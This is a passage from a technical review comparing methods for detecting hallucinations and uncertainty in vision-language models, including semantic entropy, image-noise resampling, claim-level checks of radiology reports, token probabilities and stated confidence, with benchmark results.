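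A temperature that works well for one model can work poorly for another. In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) needed varied but readable reports from two radiology models. After reading samples at several temperatures, they chose 0.5 for MedVersa and 5.0 for RaDialog. In the earlier bag example, a temperature of 5 would give "pouch", "bag" and "pocket" probabilities of 38%, 34% and 28%, which is close to picking at random. RaDialog's distribution must be far more concentrated than that example's if its reports still made sense at that temperature.

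### Deciding which answers mean the same thing

To compare two answers, A and B, the program has to check whether A entails B and whether B entails A. Fifteen answers form 105 pairs, so comparing all of them takes up to 210 checks. In the study by Wienholt and colleagues, these checks took more compute than generating the answers.

Two shortcuts reduce the number of entailment checks. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group, assuming that all members of a group mean the same thing. For groups of 9, 4 and 2, this takes at most 68 checks. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025), a method for text questions, groups identical answers before calling the entailment model. This saves the most checks when answers are short; for example, fifteen replies of "pneumonia" need none.

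Several kinds of model can check whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. They labelled 300 answers by hand and found that it judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on one set of text questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with those of people. Wienholt and colleagues had the vision-language model judge its own answers, which is convenient, but the same mistake can affect both the answers and the grouping. If the model wrongly treats two medical terms as synonyms, it will use them interchangeably and then put them in the same group.

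Gautam and colleagues also tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They computed one embedding per answer and grouped answers with similar embeddings, which is much faster than running an entailment model on every pair. Neither approach was better overall, and small choices could matter more than the approach. On the radiology questions with the shortest labels, semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-VL had an AUROC of 0.778 with embeddings of the answers alone. Adding the question to each answer lowered it to 0.651, probably because the shared text made all the embeddings similar. With the entailment classifier, the AUROC hardly changed (0.764 and 0.772).

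An extreme case from the same study shows how grouping fails. When asked whether there were abnormalities in the lung tissue, Qwen2.5-VL consistently gave the correct answer, no, but worded it in various ways, such as "No", "No findings" and "No visible abnormalities". The embedding method split these replies into ten groups and the entailment classifier split them into two, so the model looked uncertain.

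The other question asked which lobe of the brain contained a lesion. The correct answer was the right frontal lobe, but the model's answers included the left frontal, left parietal and right frontal lobes. The embedding method put nearly all of them in one group, which would give a low score even though the answers seriously disagreed. The entailment classifier separated left from right, but put two almost identical sentences about the left frontal lobe in different groups.

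Better software would fix many of these errors, but whether two answers belong in the same group sometimes depends on what the answer is for. For example, a model might answer "pouch" for a photograph whose reference answer is "bag". If the samples contain both words and the checker treats them as synonyms, the measured disagreement disappears, along with the warning that "pouch" might be wrong. If the checker treats them as different, the entropy is the same as if the samples had been split between "pouch" and "umbrella". Ta and colleagues point out that entropy ignores how close two meanings are. They also show that averaging the distances between all the answers can give a higher score even when the answers agree, because two wordings of the same answer can have different embeddings.

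A similar problem arises when one answer is more specific than another. "Bacterial pneumonia" entails "pneumonia", but not the reverse, so the two-way test separates them even though both may be correct. In a test by Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, and semantic entropy wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation. Accepting entailment in one direction would fix this case but cause worse errors, because "pneumonia" could then group "bacterial pneumonia" with "viral pneumonia", which needs different treatment. It may be safer to tell the model how specific to be, for example by asking for a year.

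Multiple-choice answers don't need to be grouped by meaning, because a program can count the letters. However, four options allow at most four distinct answers, so the entropy cannot exceed log 4, or 0.60 in base 10, compared with 1.18 for 15 open answers. A threshold chosen on open questions will therefore be too high for multiple choice. The format also has limited use outside tests, since a blind person who photographs a tin to learn what it contains cannot supply four options.

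### An early comparison on image questions

Before researchers applied semantic entropy to radiology, Eisenschlos, Maina and colleagues (2024) carried out what they describe as the first in-depth analysis of confidence scores for models of this kind, in *Selectively Answering Visual Questions*. They used about 4,000 questions from VizWiz, a collection of blind people's photographs, and 1,000 from UNK-VQA, which was made by altering images or questions from an existing test. Both benchmarks include unanswerable questions. The team counted only the cases where a model attempted an answer.

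They sampled ten answers at temperature 0.7 and compared four confidence scores:

- likelihood, the probability of the answer;
- repetition, the share of samples that match the most common answer;
- diversity, one minus the number of different answers divided by the number of samples;
- AVG BLEU, their own combination of probability and agreement.

Repetition is sample consistency turned round so that a high value means confidence. It and diversity count answers as the same only if the text matches exactly, so "bag" and "a bag" count as disagreement. AVG BLEU allows for partial matches. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores how many words and short phrases two texts share, and the combined score is

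$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i,j} p(a_i)\,\mathrm{BLEU}(a_i,a_j)$$

where *k* is the number of different answers and $p(a_i)$ is the probability of answer $a_i$.

The AUROC values on VizWiz include two text-only models, PaLM 2 and Falcon, which received a person's description in place of the photograph:

| Score | LLaVA 13B | Flamingo 3B | BLIP-2 | PaLM 2 (text) | Falcon (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.688 | 0.887 | 0.660 | 0.575 | 0.738 |
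| Repetition | 0.693 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.727 | 0.840 |
| Diversity | 0.704 | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.862 |
| AVG BLEU | 0.705 | 0.881 | 0.726 | 0.736 | 0.851 |

Sampling clearly beat likelihood on both text-only models, but neither was clearly better overall on the models given the image. Likelihood did much better than repetition and diversity on Flamingo, worse on BLIP-2 and about the same on LLaVA. On UNK-VQA, all four scores were between 0.60 and 0.62 for LLaVA, and likelihood did slightly better than the others for Flamingo. The BLIP-2 figures are less reliable than the rest because the model attempted only about 11% of the questions.

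AVG BLEU was never the worst of the four on VizWiz, and its advantage was larger when accuracy had to be high. If LLaVA had to be right on 80% of the questions it answered, AVG BLEU let it answer 33.3% of those it had attempted, compared with 28.4% for repetition and 20.8% for likelihood. But it needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work on a model that returns only text. BLEU also gives no credit for related words such as "pouch" and "bag". Eisenschlos and colleagues tried two trained similarity measures in place of BLEU with Flamingo and found little difference.

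These models are all old now, and the comparison did not include semantic entropy. Still, an advantage found on text questions may not carry over to images, so a developer should also test likelihood if the model provides it.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

A radiology report or a long description contains many claims, and two samples will rarely agree on all of them. If the program compared whole texts, nearly every one would form its own group and the entropy would always be close to its maximum. Regenerating one sentence at a time does not solve this, because the new sentence may be about something else.

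Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this problem in 21 biographies that GPT-4 had written. They split the biographies into 150 separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times. They scored each claim by the entropy of those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

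Zhang and colleagues could leave out the questions, because reports on the same X-ray mostly cover the same topics. Their method, RadFlag, produces one candidate report at temperature 0.1 and ten more at the raised temperature. For each sentence in the candidate, GPT-4 counts how many of the ten reports support it. The method flags a sentence in a MedVersa report if fewer than six do, and in a RaDialog report if fewer than four do. The team set these limits using 300 reports, aiming to keep mistaken flags on true sentences to about 5%, and tested them on another 208.

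On MedVersa, 73% of the flagged sentences were hallucinations, but the method caught only 28% of all hallucinations. The figures for RaDialog were 71% and 24%. About 37% of all MedVersa's sentences were hallucinated, and so were 31% of its unflagged sentences. A radiologist should therefore recheck flagged sentences, but should not trust a sentence just because it has no flag.

Results also varied with the subject of the sentence. Of 63 flagged sentences about devices such as tubes and catheters, 54 were hallucinated, compared with only 9 of 16 about the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The method was more useful for picking out bad reports. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flagged sentences contained 4.2 hallucinations on average, while the other 151 contained 1.9. For RaDialog's reports, the difference was smaller, 3.6 against 2.7.

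Some of the misses follow from the rules for counting support. Radiologists often leave normal findings unsaid, so a sentence such as "no pneumothorax" (no air around the lung) counts as supported by every report that doesn't mention one. RadFlag would flag a MedVersa sentence that wrongly rules out a condition only if at least five of the ten samples reported that condition. A sample also counts as support if it differs only in degree. If the candidate report describes a mildly enlarged heart and the samples call it moderately enlarged, the sentence passes. But when Zhang and colleagues compared sentences with the radiologist's report to decide which were hallucinated, they counted the same difference as an error, so RadFlag could not catch some of the errors that its own evaluation counted.

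GPT-4 judged both how many samples supported each sentence and whether the sentence was a hallucination. To check the hallucination judgements, three clinicians labelled 547 sentences, and GPT-4 agreed with them 84% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if GPT-4 misreads a phrase in the same way for both judgements, the method will appear more accurate than it is.

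## Altering the image to expose uncertainty that resampling misses

Resampling rarely exposes a confident mistake, such as "pouch" for a bag, because every run draws from the same probabilities, which favor the wrong answer. A small change to the image, such as added noise, changes those probabilities. If the model favors "pouch" because of pixel details that have little to do with the object, some altered copies will produce "bag". The change should not affect the right answer, so a different answer from the model is a sign of uncertainty.

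### How a confident reading of the image hides uncertainty

Ta and colleagues found that resampling misses errors when the model's internal view of the image is sharp. To measure that sharpness separately from the answer, they applied the language model's output layer, which normally scores the next word, to the final internal values at every visual token, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives a probability for each word at each place in the image. The visual entropy is the average over the *N* visual tokens:

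$$H_{\mathrm{vis}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}\Big)$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of word *k* at token *i*. A token that gives "pouch" 97% and "bag" 3% has an entropy of 0.13 (natural logarithms), while one that spreads its probability evenly over four words has 1.39.

Ta and colleagues examined the questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly among the 600 adversarial items in VILP, a set of 900. They compared the 20% with the lowest visual entropy, where semantic entropy stayed low, to the 20% with the highest visual entropy. Adding noise to the images raised semantic entropy even where visual entropy was low. The mean increase was 0.16 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.09 for Gemma 3. On VLMs are Biased, a second set of misleading images, the increase was 0.08 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.09 for Gemma 3, though the Gemma 3 result could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

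This comparison included only wrong answers. Noise might raise the entropy of right answers just as much, and then the score would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure of visual entropy is also crude, because the average gives the background as much weight as the object the question asks about.

Whether these images are ambiguous is also debatable. Ta and colleagues call them ambiguous, but also describe VILP as a set where language cues suggest an answer that contradicts the picture. A model could fail such a question because it follows the wording and largely ignores a clear image. Its low semantic entropy would then come partly from its reliance on the wording, and not only from a sharp internal view of the image.

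### Rephrasing the question

An earlier method left the image alone and altered the question. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, reasoned that a model which understands a question should give the same answer when the wording changes. Their method works on models that return only text:

1. Ask the question and keep the answer.
2. Give the image and that answer to a small question-writing model, which produces a question that should have the same answer.
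3. Put the new question to the original model and check whether the answer is the same.
4. Repeat with up to five new questions and record the share of matching answers.

Many of the new questions are not true rephrasings. For a surfing photograph and the answer "water", the small model wrote "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the man surfing on?" The method still worked to some extent, since more consistent answers were more often right on all three test sets. The relation was weakest on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to defeat strong models. The small model also sees an answer that may be wrong, and it can repeat the mistake in its question, for example by asking "what is the pouch made of?" when the object is not a pouch.

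Keeping only questions where the new answers match the first can reduce the share the system answers overall. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, BLIP could answer 25% of the questions with an error rate of 20%, using its own confidence to choose them. Among questions where all five new answers matched the first, it could answer 44%. But only about 40% of the questions passed that test, so the system would answer roughly 18% of the whole set, down from 25%. Requiring just one match keeps about 88% of the questions, and BLIP could answer 30% of those, or about 26% of the whole set.

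On these figures, consistency adds little for a system that already has the model's confidence. It is more useful when a company's interface gives no probabilities. Khan and Fu also found that consistency and confidence rank questions differently, so consistency can expose some confident errors. However, the models they tested (ALBEF, BLIP and BLIP-2) were small or are now old. The five versions of each question also use the same image, so they don't test whether the image itself is misleading the model.

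### Altering the image and the question together

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, changed both the image and the question. They made five blurred copies of the image, with radii from 0.6 to 1.4, and had a small language model rephrase the question five times, at temperatures rising from 0.1 to 0.5. They paired the blurs and rephrasings in order, from the mildest of each to the strongest. The vision-language model answered each pair once, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of the five answers after grouping them by meaning.

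They marked an answer as a hallucination if the entropy exceeded 1. With natural logarithms, this happens only when no three of the five answers agree, since a 3–1–1 split has an entropy of 0.95 and a 2–2–1 split has 1.05. With base-2 logarithms, the 3–1–1 split would have an entropy of 1.37 and would also be marked.

The results are detection accuracies, the share of answers that the method correctly sorts into hallucinated and not hallucinated. Accuracy is harder to interpret than AUROC because it depends on how often the model errs. If a model is wrong on 75 of 100 questions, marking every answer as a hallucination is 75% accurate. For LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) on the 218 questions of MM-Vet, the figures were:

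| What changes between samples | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 72.5% |
| Question only | 74.3% |
| Image only | 77.1% |
| Both | 82.1% |

The method sorted 21 more questions correctly when it altered both the image and the question than when it altered neither, but the gain depended heavily on the settings. Accuracy was 82.1% with the chosen settings, a rephrasing model of 3 billion parameters and blur radii from 0.6 to 1.4. It fell to 73.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model, 50.9% with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 74.3% with radii from 0.6 to 1.0. Zhang and colleagues compared these settings on the same 218 questions they used for the 82.1% result, so that figure may partly reflect a lucky choice.

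The main results also probably contain a copying error. In one row, the semantic entropy figures for five models on the MMMU test exactly match those for the other five, in the same order. The reported advantage on MMMU is therefore unreliable for at least half the models.

A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), extended the approach to video, audio and three-dimensional data. On three image tests, the method had an AUROC between 0.635 and 0.680, compared with 0.601 to 0.658 for semantic entropy. With GPT-4o on MM-Vet, its AUROC was 0.561, which is higher than semantic entropy's 0.528 but barely better than guessing.

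Changing both inputs also makes it harder to tell where the uncertainty comes from. To examine this, Ta and colleagues paired every rephrasing of the question with every noisy copy of the image. They grouped the answers by meaning and calculated each group's purity, which is the largest share of its answers that came from one rephrasing (text purity) or one noisy copy (image purity). Suppose there are four rephrasings and four noisy copies, and two rephrasings always lead to "pouch" while the other two always lead to "bag". Each group contains eight answers, with four from each of its two rephrasings and two from each copy, so its text purity is 50% and its image purity is 25%.

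On VILP, Qwen2.5-VL had a text purity of 54.3% and an image purity of 38.8%, so its answers seem to depend more on the question's wording than on the image noise. The gap was much smaller for Gemma 3, which had a text purity of 37.4% and an image purity of 34.6%. However, a grid with fewer rephrasings than noisy copies would by itself raise the text purity.

The source of the uncertainty matters for an app that must decide whether to ask a blind user for another photograph, because uncertainty caused by the question's wording is little evidence about the photograph. It matters less for a system that only withholds doubtful answers, because an answer that changes with the wording may well be wrong, whatever the reason.

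### Comparing clean and distorted medical images

Medical images leave less room for alteration because heavy noise can hide the shadow that the question is about. But a model that relies on the usual answer to such a question may not react to a slight change. In *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems by using both slightly and heavily altered images.

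They first sampled ten answers, each from a slightly altered copy. The changes included rotations of up to 10 degrees, crops that kept at least 90% of the image, and brightness changes of up to 20%. They then sampled answers from a noisier version, matched the groups of answers from the two sets, and combined the probabilities:

$$P_{\mathrm{con}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)P-\alpha P'\big)$$

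Here *P* holds the probabilities of the groups for the slightly altered images, *P′* holds those for the distorted image, and α is 1. The softmax turns the results back into probabilities, and the uncertainty score is their entropy.

Suppose the model's answers on the slightly altered scans are 60% "right lower lobe" and 40% "left lower lobe". Plain semantic entropy is 0.67. If the answers on the distorted scan split the same way, the combined score is 0.69. If they are instead 10% right and 90% left, the score falls to 0.54, because the model stopped preferring the right lobe when the detail was removed, so that preference probably came from the image.

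The formula can give misleading scores when the answers within each set are unanimous. If every answer from both sets is "right lower lobe", there is only one group and the score is 0, even though distorting the image did not change the answers. If the answers for the distorted scan are all "left lower lobe" instead, the score rises to 0.19. A model that always names the same lobe out of habit would therefore look more certain than one that had used the image. The method can reduce the effect of such a habit when the answers are mixed, but it cannot detect a habit that determines every answer.

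On 12,143 open questions about chest X-rays, the CheXagent model gave these results:

| Version of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, original image | 0.865 |
| Semantic entropy, slight alterations | 0.863 |
| Semantic entropy, strong alterations | 0.857 |
| Comparison with distorted image only | 0.874 |
| Comparison and slight alterations | 0.878 |

Slight alterations to the image did not help on their own, and strong ones made results worse. This is evidence against the claim that altering the image always exposes hidden uncertainty, though resampling may already work well for CheXagent. Gains were larger on the open questions of VQA-RAD (0.765 against 0.730), but there are only 200 of them.

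Gautam and colleagues, a separate group, tested the comparison with distorted images in their HEDGE framework. For each question they sampled ten answers from the original image and ten from distorted ones, then computed both scores. They used two medical test sets and varied the prompt, the grouping method and whether the grouping included the question, which gives 32 settings per model:

| Model | Comparison score higher | Equal | Semantic entropy higher |
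|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemma | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25 | 1 | 6 |
| LLaVA-Med | 13 | 0 | 19 |

Many of the differences are small enough to be noise. In the best setting for Qwen2.5-VL, the comparison score had an AUROC of 0.891 and semantic entropy had 0.876. Liao and colleagues had reported a gain on LLaVA-Med, but in one setting for that model the comparison score had the lower AUROC, at 0.725 against 0.753 for semantic entropy. The comparison score also used twice as many answers, so part of its advantage may come from the larger sample.

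The method had its clearest advantage with very few samples. With one answer from the original image and one from a distorted copy, it scored 0.59 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL on radiology questions, depending on the prompt. With only two answers, the formula gives 0 if they agree and more if they differ, so it mostly checks whether the distortion changed the answer. A system with time for only two runs could make that check without the formula.

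### Altering only the image

Ta and colleagues kept the question fixed and made only a slight change to the image. Their method, Visual Semantic Entropy, differs from ordinary semantic entropy in how it samples the answers and in how it scores them:

1. Ask the question about the original image at temperature 0 and keep this answer.
2. Make ten copies of the image, each with different random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 20, where pixel brightness normally runs from 0 to 255.
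3. Ask the same question once about each copy, at temperature 1.0.
4. Group the ten answers by meaning, using distances from an entailment model.
5. In each group, choose as its prototype the answer with the smallest total distance to the others.
6. Compute the distances between prototypes and weight them by the sizes of the groups.

The score is

$$U=\sum_{k\neq l} w_k\,w_l\,d(p_k,p_l)$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*, $p_k$ is its prototype and *d* is the distance in meaning. Suppose six answers mean "pouch", three "bag" and one "pocket", so the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let the distance be 0.4 between "pouch" and "bag", 0.5 between "pouch" and "pocket", and 0.6 between "bag" and "pocket". The sum includes each pair in both orders, so

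$$U=2\,(0.6\times0.3\times0.4+0.6\times0.1\times0.5+0.3\times0.1\times0.6)=0.24$$

A program that counted each pair once would return 0.12. If all three distances were 0.9, as they might be for "pouch", "umbrella" and "dog", Visual Semantic Entropy would double to 0.49. Semantic entropy for the same groups would stay at 0.90 because it does not depend on the distances.

With one prototype per group, different wordings of the same answer no longer add to the score. Weighting by distance is less obviously right, because two answers with similar meanings produce a low score even if only one is acceptable. A model that splits its answers between "pouch" and "bag" therefore looks fairly certain.

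Ta and colleagues tested the method on five sets of image questions. The AUROC for two of their models was:

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL, semantic entropy | Qwen2.5-VL, Visual Semantic Entropy | Gemma 3, semantic entropy | Gemma 3, Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.702 | 0.783 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| OK-VQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| MM-Vet | 0.716 | 0.781 | 0.722 | 0.778 |
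| VILP | 0.535 | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs are Biased | 0.728 | 0.826 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

The method did better in every case, but the VILP results are disappointing because Ta and colleagues had demonstrated the problem on that set. On Qwen2.5-VL, a wrong answer still got a lower uncertainty score than a right one in about 35% of pairs. On Gemma 3, the gain was too small to matter. Many confident errors on VILP must therefore still get low scores despite the noise, and an app that relied on these scores would show those errors to the user.

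On A-OKVQA, whose questions need common sense and general knowledge, Ta and colleagues also tested the two changes separately:

| Model | Semantic entropy | With noise added | Prototype distances, no noise | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.762 | 0.798 |

Noise accounts for most of the gain. A developer who already computes semantic entropy can therefore get much of the benefit by adding noise to the image before each sample, without changing the scoring code. Both methods use ten answers, and Ta and colleagues describe their running times as similar. In practice, adding noise may be slightly slower, because a server can process an unaltered image once and reuse the result but must process each of the ten noisy copies separately.

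The evidence that noise helps other scores is weaker than it looks. Ta and colleagues report that adding noise to semantic nearest neighbour entropy, a score based on the similarity of every pair of answers, raised its result on Qwen2.5-VL from 0.700 to 0.720. But their main results list 0.744 for this score on Qwen2.5-VL without noise and 0.700 on Gemma 3, so someone may have copied the wrong column. If 0.744 is correct, noise made the score perform worse.

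### Whether noise reveals more than sensitivity to noise

One objection is that the score only shows how easily noise disturbs the model. A correct answer might change under noise because, for example, the label in the image is small, while a wrong answer might stay the same however much noise is added. In either case, the score would be little evidence of whether the model had understood the image.

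To test this, Ta and colleagues used an image segmentation model to find the regions containing the objects named in the A-OKVQA questions and answers, then added noise only inside those regions or only outside them. If the score measured only a general sensitivity to noise, the noise's location should make little difference.

| Where the noise is | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Inside the relevant regions | 0.791 |
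| Outside them | 0.752 |
| Whole image | 0.783 |

Noise inside the regions was more informative, which supports Ta and colleagues, but noise outside them also worked surprisingly well. The whole-image figure matches the one for Qwen2.5-VL, where the same scoring without noise gave 0.711. Noise outside the regions therefore added 0.041 and noise inside added 0.080, so leaving the relevant objects untouched still gave about half the benefit.

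The background can be evidence, as when a beach helps to identify a surfboard, and the segmentation model may have missed relevant objects. This could explain some of the result, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the score reflects visual ambiguity rather than instability caused by noise. Ta and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.6 between the whole-image scores and the scores for noise inside the regions, so the two share only 36% of their variance.

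Other alterations worked too, so the result does not depend on this type of noise. Hiding patches of the image gave 0.793 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.783 on Gemma 3, slightly better than noise, although these were the best results from several strengths. Small rotations and shifts gave 0.759 and 0.742. Blur was the best of the simple filters on Gemma 3 (0.782) but the worst on Qwen2.5-VL (0.749). In the earlier *VL-Uncertainty* experiments, detection accuracy was 82.1% with blur and 73.9% with noise. No single alteration seems best for every model, and a stronger alteration does not reliably improve the score. When Ta and colleagues raised the noise's standard deviation from 20 towards 500, the AUROC fell slightly.

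*Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) compares blurring an image with mixing in a different background, a change more likely to cause hallucinations. Semantic entropy rose slightly in both cases and did not separate the harmful change from the mild one. The paper proposes its own score and reports that the score stays steady under blur and rises sharply when the background changes, so its authors had an interest in finding a weakness in semantic entropy. Still, the result is a reason not to read every rise in entropy as a sign that the answer has become wrong.

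### Comparisons by other groups

Apart from the HEDGE results, most of the figures so far come from researchers comparing their own method with someone else's. They choose the settings and can easily put more effort into the new method than into the old one. Ta and colleagues' tests of the earlier methods show how much this can matter. On MM-Vet, Zhang and colleagues had reported that VL-Uncertainty beat semantic entropy on all ten of their models. Ta and colleagues found that semantic entropy did better on both of theirs, with an AUROC of 0.716 against 0.659 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.722 against 0.693 on Gemma 3. The two studies used different models and a different measure, so the later result does not refute the earlier one, but VL-Uncertainty's advantage clearly does not hold everywhere.

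Wang and colleagues, who had no competing method of their own, tested how well uncertainty scores separate flawed inputs from clean ones. On Qwen2.5-VL, VL-Uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.61 for flawed images, 0.64 for flawed questions and 0.63 for mismatches between the two, while semantic entropy with the same sampling settings had 0.65, 0.67 and 0.63. The gap was wider on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, where VL-Uncertainty had 0.51, 0.62 and 0.62 and semantic entropy had 0.59, 0.70 and 0.66.

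The margins of error are 0.04 to 0.07, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but altering the inputs showed no sign of an advantage, possibly because blurring an already blurred photograph changes little. The sampling method mattered far more. In the benchmark's main runs on Qwen2.5-VL, which used different generation settings, semantic entropy reached 0.85, 0.89 and 0.80.

These tests concern flawed inputs, so they do not settle how well VL-Uncertainty detects wrong answers. Wang and colleagues did not include Visual Semantic Entropy among their five methods for vision-language models, so the evidence for it still comes from its developers' own comparisons. A hospital or app developer considering Visual Semantic Entropy could check it on a few hundred questions with known answers, sampling ten answers from the original image and ten from noisy copies, then comparing how well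 each set identifies the model's mistakes.

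## Using token probabilities, stated confidence or answer embeddings instead

Measuring disagreement takes about ten runs of the model, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Other scores use the token probabilities of a single answer, the confidence estimate the model generates when prompted, or the internal values it computes. A developer's options depend first on access. Anyone can prompt a model for a confidence estimate, but some online interfaces return no token probabilities, and hardly any return internal values.

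### Token probabilities

A score based on the probabilities of an answer's tokens needs only one run. The usual building block is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is 0 for a token with a probability of 1 and grows as the probability falls. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, the average and maximum are

$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\mathrm{avg}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t,\qquad \mathrm{NLL}_{\mathrm{max}}=\max_t\,(-\log p_t)$$

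Suppose a model answers a question about a brain scan with "right frontal lobe", and the three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. It could instead answer "The lesion is in the right frontal lobe", where the five extra tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.99.

| Answer | Total NLL | Average NLL | Maximum NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "right frontal lobe" | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
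| The full sentence | 1.08 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

The model's uncertainty about "right" is the same in both answers, but the predictable words around it in the sentence halve the average. The maximum stays the same, though it would be just as high if the uncertain token were a harmless choice between "The" and "A". *EVADE* (2026), a method for diagnosis from medical images, turns the average into a confidence by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This gives 0.75 for the short answer and 0.87 for the sentence, so the longer answer looks more reliable.

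Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the answer can be a single letter. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.62, "B" 0.25, "C" 0.08 and "D" 0.03, the confidence in A is 0.62 and its NLL is 0.48. Some programs divide each probability by the total for the four letters, 0.98, which raises the confidence in A to 0.63.

A developer can sometimes compute entropy from only the most likely tokens. *Don't Blink* (2026) uses the top 20 at each step, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

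Chun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMet*, compared several scores on three sets of open questions and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The average AUROC values for Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) were:

| Score | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of the answer | 0.475 | 0.301 |
| Entropy over the option labels | – | 0.675 |
| Stated confidence | 0.642 | 0.560 |
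| Probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.714 | 0.733 |
| Entropy of repeated answers | 0.657 | 0.714 |

Negative log-likelihood did worse than guessing in both columns, so right answers often had lower probabilities than wrong ones. Length may be part of the cause, since a right answer with an explanation can have a lower total probability than a one-letter wrong answer. Asking the model whether its answer was correct, and reading the probability of "Yes", worked better than repeated sampling and needed only one extra run. But Eisenschlos and colleagues found likelihood competitive with sampling on some older models, so these rankings may not hold elsewhere.

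A high token probability also doesn't show that the model used the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined the 20% of answers least sensitive to the image in each test. On HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions and edited pictures, for most models 25% to 30% of these answers were wrong despite above-median confidence. The share was 5% to 15% on POPE, a test of whether objects are present.

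### Asking the model for its confidence

Measuring stated confidence requires only the model's text output. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, told models to reason step by step, then give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* ran the model a second time, giving it its own answer and asking only for a number, but 4% to 11% of the replies didn't contain one. A safety check needs a rule for such replies, and treating them as uncertain seems safest.

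Xuan and colleagues measured calibration on several tests, including MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and MathVision, which has mathematical problems with diagrams:

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
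| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |

Most of the models were overconfident across a wide range of confidence levels. If nearly all of GPT-4.1's calibration error came from overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 97% on both tests, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on the second. In that case, a user could not have told from its average stated confidence which test was harder.

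Ordinary training probably explains part of this, because it rewards good answers but doesn't reward models for stating percentages that match how often they are right. The prompt may also raise the percentages, since one of Xuan and colleagues' prompts includes a sample reply with a confidence of 80%.

Images make calibration worse. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.008 when it received mathematical functions as formulas and 0.353 when it received the same functions as pictures. Xuan and colleagues observed that models often state high confidence regardless of how well they can reason about the picture.

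OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can work with the image during their reasoning, were the best calibrated. The reason is unclear because both are closed models from the same company. All the models in the table are now old, but confident errors remain common in RadLE 2.0's newer results.

Changing the prompt helps only a little. Xuan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL 72B to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description before answering. Across a set of tasks that includes the mathematical functions, this lowered the ECE from 0.431 to 0.365, which is still far too high for a user to treat the model's stated confidence as a probability.

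The stated confidence may also depend little on the reasoning before it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) changed parts of a model's reasoning and measured how far the probabilities of the possible confidence values shifted. Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in its reading of the image barely changed in 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% after training meant to improve calibration. A confidence score could still be accurate if it depended directly on the image and question, but it would not be evidence that the reasoning was sound.

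### Training stated confidence

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two open models to state better confidence on multiple-choice medical questions. They posed each training question in four versions, combining the real image or a black one with the original options or shuffled options that included new wrong answers. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target for its confidence. Training then reduced a weighted sum of four penalties:

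- the Brier penalty, the squared gap between confidence and target, which is 0.04 for a confidence of 0.9 and a target of 0.7;
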